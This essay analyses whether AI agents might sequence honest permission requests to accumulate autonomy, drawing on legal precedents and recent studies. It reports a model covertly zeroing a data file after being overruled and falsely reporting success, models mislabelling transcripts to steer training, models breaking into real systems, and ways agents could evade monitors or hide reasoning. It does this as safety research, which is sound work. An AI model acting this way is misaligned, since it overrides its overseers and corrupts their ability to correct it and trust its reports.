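These cases support different parts of the argument about AI agents. The hip implant is good evidence that valid approvals can lead to a result nobody foresaw, but not that anyone can plan such a result. The NAACP's campaign is good evidence that people can plan a sequence of cases over decades, but the Supreme Court knowingly accepted the result. The car manufacturers come closest to combining planning with an outcome the decision-makers might have rejected, though Galanter presents his whole analysis as tentative and notes that legal tradition and judges' own preferences also shape the rules.

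Institutions that learned to judge the combined effect of separate approvals usually did so slowly. This took forty years for metal-on-metal hips, fourteen years from the European directive to the ruling against Ireland, and about four years from the first pipeline application to the American judgment. In each case, someone who had not made the original decision pointed out the problem. Australia's joint registry, for example, reported problems with the ASR XL hip in September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared it. A company could copy this by having someone other than the agent or the approving engineers record which incidents each permission contributed to.

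An AI agent could move much faster than any of these institutions. The hip implant's ancestry grew by about two devices a year, while some testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts saw 50 or more requests in one session. Few of those would be standing grants, but even six standing grants in six months would leave engineers little time to learn from one before deciding on the next. If they wait for harm to occur before concluding that the permissions add up to too much autonomy, the agent may already have every permission it sought.

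The agent might also know its reviewers better than a litigant knows a judge. Frequent litigants learn about courts from years of cases, but an agent with access to the company's code reviews and messages could read years of its engineers' decisions in an afternoon and learn which engineers worry about security and which approve quickly. The engineers could reduce this advantage by choosing the reviewer at random, or by keeping discussions about the agent's permissions where it can't read them.

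Other differences favour the engineers. They can usually withdraw a permission in a day, whereas a surgeon has to operate again to remove a hip implant, and a cleared forest takes decades to grow back. A company can legally refuse a request that resembles one it granted earlier, whereas the law required the FDA to accept predicates that its own officials distrusted. Engineers can also ask the agent what it intends to request next, which a judge usually can't ask a litigant.

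But the NAACP and the pipeline company both faced opponents who wanted to stop them and had the right to be heard. An agent asking for permission inside a company may face no such opponent unless the company assigns someone to argue against its requests.

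## Whether an AI agent would plan across requests

In the earlier example of ten overlapping pairs, an agent that planned its requests gained twice as many surplus permissions as one whose requests came in random order. A planning agent could also choose its evidence, its moment, and the permissions that make later refusals harder. To do this over several months, it would need five things:

- a goal that wider autonomy serves
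- a horizon longer than one request, so that it gives weight to permissions it might gain later
- memory, or a disposition stable enough to carry the plan from one session to the next
- a good model of its overseers
- influence over which requests they see

Deployed agents already have some influence over requests, since Codex can propose standing rules and Claude Code decides when most of its pauses happen. Evidence for the other four requirements is less direct.

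### Memory and a longer horizon

Many coding agents don't remember earlier sessions, but they can read what those sessions left behind. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated research team and told it it had been working there for two months. The session began with only a minimal log, but the model read the team's messages, found objections it had supposedly raised to an experiment, and continued the dispute. The billing agent could do the same with its company's messages, and the settings file would show which permissions it already had.

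An agent may not need memory to carry out a plan across sessions. Every new session can follow the rule "Ask for the narrowest useful permission not yet in the settings file", which would give the agent all ten surplus permissions. Separate sessions would only need to share a tendency to follow that rule.

Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests that they can. The researchers showed models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had followed its instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to train future models not to behave that way, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 separate calls. When the prompt said that developers would train against the "compliant" transcripts instead,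 the share fell to 16.7%. For another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

These calls shared no memory, yet most of them leaned the same way because of an effect on future models, well beyond the task at hand. This is fairly strong evidence that a model can act with distant effects in mind. But the graders gave false answers to protect a value, not to gain autonomy. The researchers had also picked transcripts about surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, which Claude models tend to treat as morally important. With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Mythos Preview mislabelled only 6.7% of transcripts and usually declined to give a label. The four models from other companies had error rates between about 1% and 14% in the original version.

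### Knowing the overseers

An agent that arranges its requests well has to predict what particular engineers will grant. Software can already do this to some extent, as Wu and colleagues showed with a system designed to spare users from permission prompts.

Language models are also very good at persuading people they know little about. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This suggests that engineers shouldn't assume an agent will argue poorly for its requests, though it doesn't show that a model could foresee how a team would respond to six requests over six months.

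### Choosing what to disclose

Several experiments test whether models can select information to suit a goal. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), one model argued for a claim and another rated its own support for the claim on a seven-point scale. Across 475 cases, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised the rating by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds.

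The difference between one round and three may not be evidence of planning. When Cheng and You replaced the receiver with a different small model, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points in one round and 1.81 in three, so one round produced most of the effect. They also found that larger models' messages varied more from round to round, which they interpret as the models adapting what they disclose. But a model could also vary its messages by trying a new argument each time.

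In *Verification Required* (2026), Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein gave a sender model 12 or 24 facts about, for example, a used car or a job applicant, and let a receiver model check only a few of them. For one pair of models, they then changed the rules so that the receiver saw the true value of anything the sender disclosed. The sender largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable facts instead. Arbital's nearest unblocked strategy predicts this pattern, but the result comes from a single pair of models whose instructions gave the sender a reason to persuade.

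However, Gemini 3 Flash left out more than any other sender and was one of the two least successful. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this partly to receivers assuming the worst about what was missing. The same model was the best receiver overall, while Kimi K2, one of the best senders, was the second-worst receiver. With only five models, this pattern may not hold generally, but a company choosing an automated reviewer should test how well it judges requests rather than how well it makes them.

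Training can also teach a model to withhold information without lying more. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act for a client, such as a tenant negotiating rent, without giving away facts the other side could exploit. A second model tried to reconstruct the client's private facts from each reply, and the researchers rewarded progress on the task and penalised leaks. In a four-billion-parameter model, the leakage score fell from 57.7% to 19.0%, while the score for serving the client rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. The researchers checked 500 replies from each model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, at similar rates before and after training.

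Choosing what to disclose is a legitimate skill, since a good negotiator doesn't reveal the client's maximum price. It becomes a problem if the agent treats its own overseers as the opposing party in a negotiation. The training covered only single replies, so it doesn't show that a model would choose what to disclose in a consistent way for months.

### When models could be vague but weren't

The most reassuring experiment, in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), used a classic economic model of advisers whose interests differ from those of the people they advise. The adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to choose an action equal to that number. The adviser wants the action to be higher by a small amount b.

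Suppose the number is the right level of autonomy for the billing agent, and the agent wants 0.12 more. If the engineers believed every report, the agent would add 0.12 to the number it reports, but engineers who know this will subtract it again. In the most informative equilibrium, the agent says only whether the number is below or above 0.26, and the engineers set its autonomy at the middle of that range, 0.13 or 0.63. An agent that knows the number is exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport.

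Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran this game with eight models and almost 40,000 messages. The models typically reported the true number plus b rather than something vague, and a listener who knows they do this can easily correct for it. Their messages conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium predicts. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

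The newer models could usually state a correct range when the researchers told them how many ranges to use. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, though the older models almost never did. But vagueness would have hurt the adviser in this experiment, because the listener had already learned to decode its messages. With b at 0.12, the adviser's average loss is about 0.014 if it reveals everything and 0.050 if it uses the two ranges. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the result can't show what models would do when vagueness would help them.

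All of these experiments, including the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, use single exchanges or short games. Velez and colleagues' study of hidden persuasion ran for eight weeks, but its chatbot followed the researchers' instructions. None of these studies both gave a model a reason to seek wider permissions and let it choose which requests to make over many sessions, so the ability central to the argument, planning across requests, remains untested.

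### Overstepping a permission and planning to widen it

An agent may be able to plan across requests but not be inclined to. Lynch and colleagues searched for bad behaviour in simulations, so their figures show what models can do under some conditions, not how often they do it in practice.

In the simulated research team, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead overruled the objection and restricted the model's right to post. The model reasoned that the team would notice a cancelled job and restart it. It replaced a data file with zeros, which made the experiment do nothing while appearing to succeed, and reported a successful run. When the lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved file, the model admitted what it had done.

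Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and 11 of those interventions were covert. The other eleven models also often intervened without permission, but they told the team, and made only one covert intervention in 220 runs.

This is the closest evidence of a model planning around its overseers, because the model predicted their response and chose a method to avoid it. But the plan lasted for one session and depended on hiding a forbidden act, whereas the billing agent would do nothing forbidden and would hide only how it chose its requests. Gemini's eventual confession also suggests that direct questions are worth asking even when an agent has kept quiet.

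Real incidents mostly involve agents taking access that nobody had given them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

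These incidents of overstepping are worrying evidence about whether models respect limits, but weak evidence that they are patient. An agent that oversteps takes what it needs for the current task, whereas one that plans to widen its permissions asks, accepts a refusal if it has to, and protects its reputation for the sake of later requests. Overstepping is a poor way to win further permissions because overseers who discover it will probably tighten the rules.

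XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during the AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. This episode comes closer to the permission problem because the model was trying to influence a person's approval, but it used deception rather than a series of honest requests.

Overstepping is also easier to find. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found no other cases as serious as the first four. A similar search would not find a well-timed honest request, because the request looks like ordinary work.

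### Why Anthropic and METR rated the risk as low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. One of its main claims, which several others depend on, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The evidence, as the blogger thezvi summarises it in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that in tests the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on selected occasions.

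An agent that arranges honest requests needs fewer of these abilities because it has no forbidden action to disguise, though it might have to keep its plan out of its written reasoning. The report covers eight ways that misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company or corrupting safety research. None of them is an agent gaining permissions by asking for them, so a low rating for those eight is weak evidence about this one.

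METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the rating, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

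If the risk is low because models can't do something yet, the rating has to be checked again whenever they improve. AISI found in December that recent models were better at evading a monitor that saw only their actions, so part of METR's reason for agreeing may already be weaker.

### How training could reward planning

An agent could learn to plan its requests even if nobody wanted it to. In reinforcement learning, trainers let a model attempt a task many times and strengthen whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. If the score comes at the end of a long task, a good score strengthens every earlier step, including a permission request near the start.

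Take permissions A and B from the earlier example, where the engineers grant both if the agent asks for the narrow one (A) first but only B if it asks for B first. Suppose the agent can make one request a week. A alone saves it 2 hours of waiting a week, B alone saves 3, and both together save 3.5. The hours saved over different periods are:

| Weeks that count toward the score | A first, then B | B first |
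|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 40.5 | 36 |

Training favours asking for B first if it scores a single week, but asking for A first if it scores twelve weeks, in which case the agent ends up with the surplus permission. The trainers rewarded only finished work, and the model doesn't need a concept of autonomy for this to happen.

An agent could learn to plan across requests only if its training tasks included standing permissions that carried over to later work and its simulated overseers judged one request at a time. If every exercise ended after a single task, training would not reward the agent for getting a permission that became useful only later.

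Some evidence suggests that rewarding results alone can teach a model to persuade. Cheng and You trained a model with three billion parameters by rewarding it whenever the receiver's support rose. Its average gain over three rounds increased from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also improved against two receivers it hadn't trained with, although for one the gain rose only from 0.80 to 0.86.

### Training on one step at a time

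*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) proposes a way to remove the incentive for such plans. Under this method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trainers score each step on its immediate result and on how useful an overseer thinks it will be in the future. Later outcomes don't affect the score. The agent can still take steps that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they are sensible.

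The researchers tested this in three small settings. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. In the second, a model had to prepare a loan application for review without a sensitive detail, and with ordinary training it learned to include the detail in coded form. In the third, a simple grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could push extra boxes into a hole unseen. Agents trained with MONA didn't learn these strategies.

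If the billing agent were trained with MONA, its reward for a request in January would not depend on the permissions that request made possible in June. The drawback is that the agent can be only about as far-sighted as its overseers. Training won't encourage a step that is useful for reasons they can't see, so the agent may do less well than one that learned from final results. A company that wants agents to run projects for months therefore has a commercial reason to reward final results anyway.

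MONA also depends on overseers who judge each step well. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would have given an agent poor training feedback. MONA doesn't prevent tricks that work within a single step either, so an overseer might still approve a request that cited twelve hand-picked reviews.

It also doesn't remove the order effect. Engineers who like to start cautiously will probably approve of an agent that asks for A before B, so the agent could learn that order directly from their approval. The company would get the same surplus permission, but because of the engineers' preference rather than the agent looking ahead.

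### What the agent gives up by waiting

One objection is that an agent that times its requests must work without useful permissions while it waits. In the example, the agent loses an hour in the first week by asking for A first, and the surplus permission then saves it half an hour in each later week. It saves time overall only if it keeps that permission for more than two weeks, so it would gain nothing by planning if the engineers reopened old grants within two weeks of approving B.

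The objection is strong when the agent badly needs a permission, or when its company may replace it soon. It is weaker when the delay is short, and it doesn't apply to an agent that only selects which facts to put in a request. But the models that mislabelled transcripts did so to influence how developers would train other models, so even an agent that expects to be replaced might value permissions that its successors would inherit.

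The engineers may also be able to tell from the logs that the agent waited. If the builds had been failing since early January because packages were missing, and the agent asked for access only in late February, the engineers could ask it why. They could compare the date each need first appeared in the logs with the date of the request. A long gap wouldn't prove anything by itself, since a careful agent might wait to see whether a problem would go away.

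### Two agents with the same record

A careful, well-meaning agent would also start with low-risk requests and wait for good evidence. By July, a planner and a well-meaning agent could have made the same six requests and given the same true reasons.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies a distinction from economics to AI agents. An employer may be unable to see what a worker does (hidden action) or what kind of worker they have hired (hidden information). Better monitoring helps with hidden action. In the billing case, however, the engineers can already see every request but can't see why the agent made it.

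Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that their agent is a planner. They notice that it asked for the narrow permission first in all ten overlapping pairs. A planner would always do this, and suppose a cautious, well-meaning agent would do it 90% of the time. The probability that the agent is a planner is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%

so the engineers have learned almost nothing.

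Economists try to solve such problems by screening, which means offering a choice that different types will make differently. For example, the engineers could ask the agent every month which permissions it no longer needs. Suppose a well-meaning agent would give up its access to the live logs 90% of the time once the bug was fixed, and a planner only 20% of the time. If the agent kept the access, the probability that it was a planner would rise from 10% to 47%. If it gave up the access, the probability would fall to about 2%.

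A planner that understood the test would give up the access to look trustworthy, so the engineers would learn little about its motives. The question would still be worth asking, because they would have removed a permission that had become only a risk.

Experiments could distinguish a planner from a well-meaning agent better than observation can. Lynch and colleagues kept the transcripts the same and changed only the consequences of the label. In a simulation, a company could similarly tell some copies of the agent that engineers reconsider every grant each month, and tell others that grants are permanent. Permanent grants give a planner more reason to ask for the narrow permission first. A well-meaning agent told the same thing might ask for less or suggest an expiry date.

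The weakness of such experiments is that a model may recognise the simulation. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

### What visible reasoning could add

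Most current agents write out some of their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a motive that their actions don't. Gemini wrote that it needed to intervene "subtly". Some of the models that mislabelled transcripts wrote that the truthful label would train away behaviour they considered right. If the billing agent wrote that asking for A first would get it both permissions, the engineers would have much better evidence than its requests alone provide.

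AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes detecting an "unsanctioned strategy" among the purposes of monitoring. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some of these changes came faster than they expected.

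These findings don't show that agents routinely hide their plans. The researchers explicitly told the models what to leave out, and even then the models had difficulty keeping it out over very long reasoning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

Still, the loss would matter more here than for most kinds of misbehaviour. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. A break-in leaves other clues, but when every request is true and openly made, the agent's reasoning may be the only one. So innocent-looking reasoning would be only weak evidence that an agent isn't planning across requests, though a written plan would be strong evidence that it is.

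The agent may also have no such plan. If training had taught it to ask for narrow permissions first, it could follow that habit without considering how much autonomy the permissions add up to. Even a complete and honest account of its reasoning would then cover only the task at hand.
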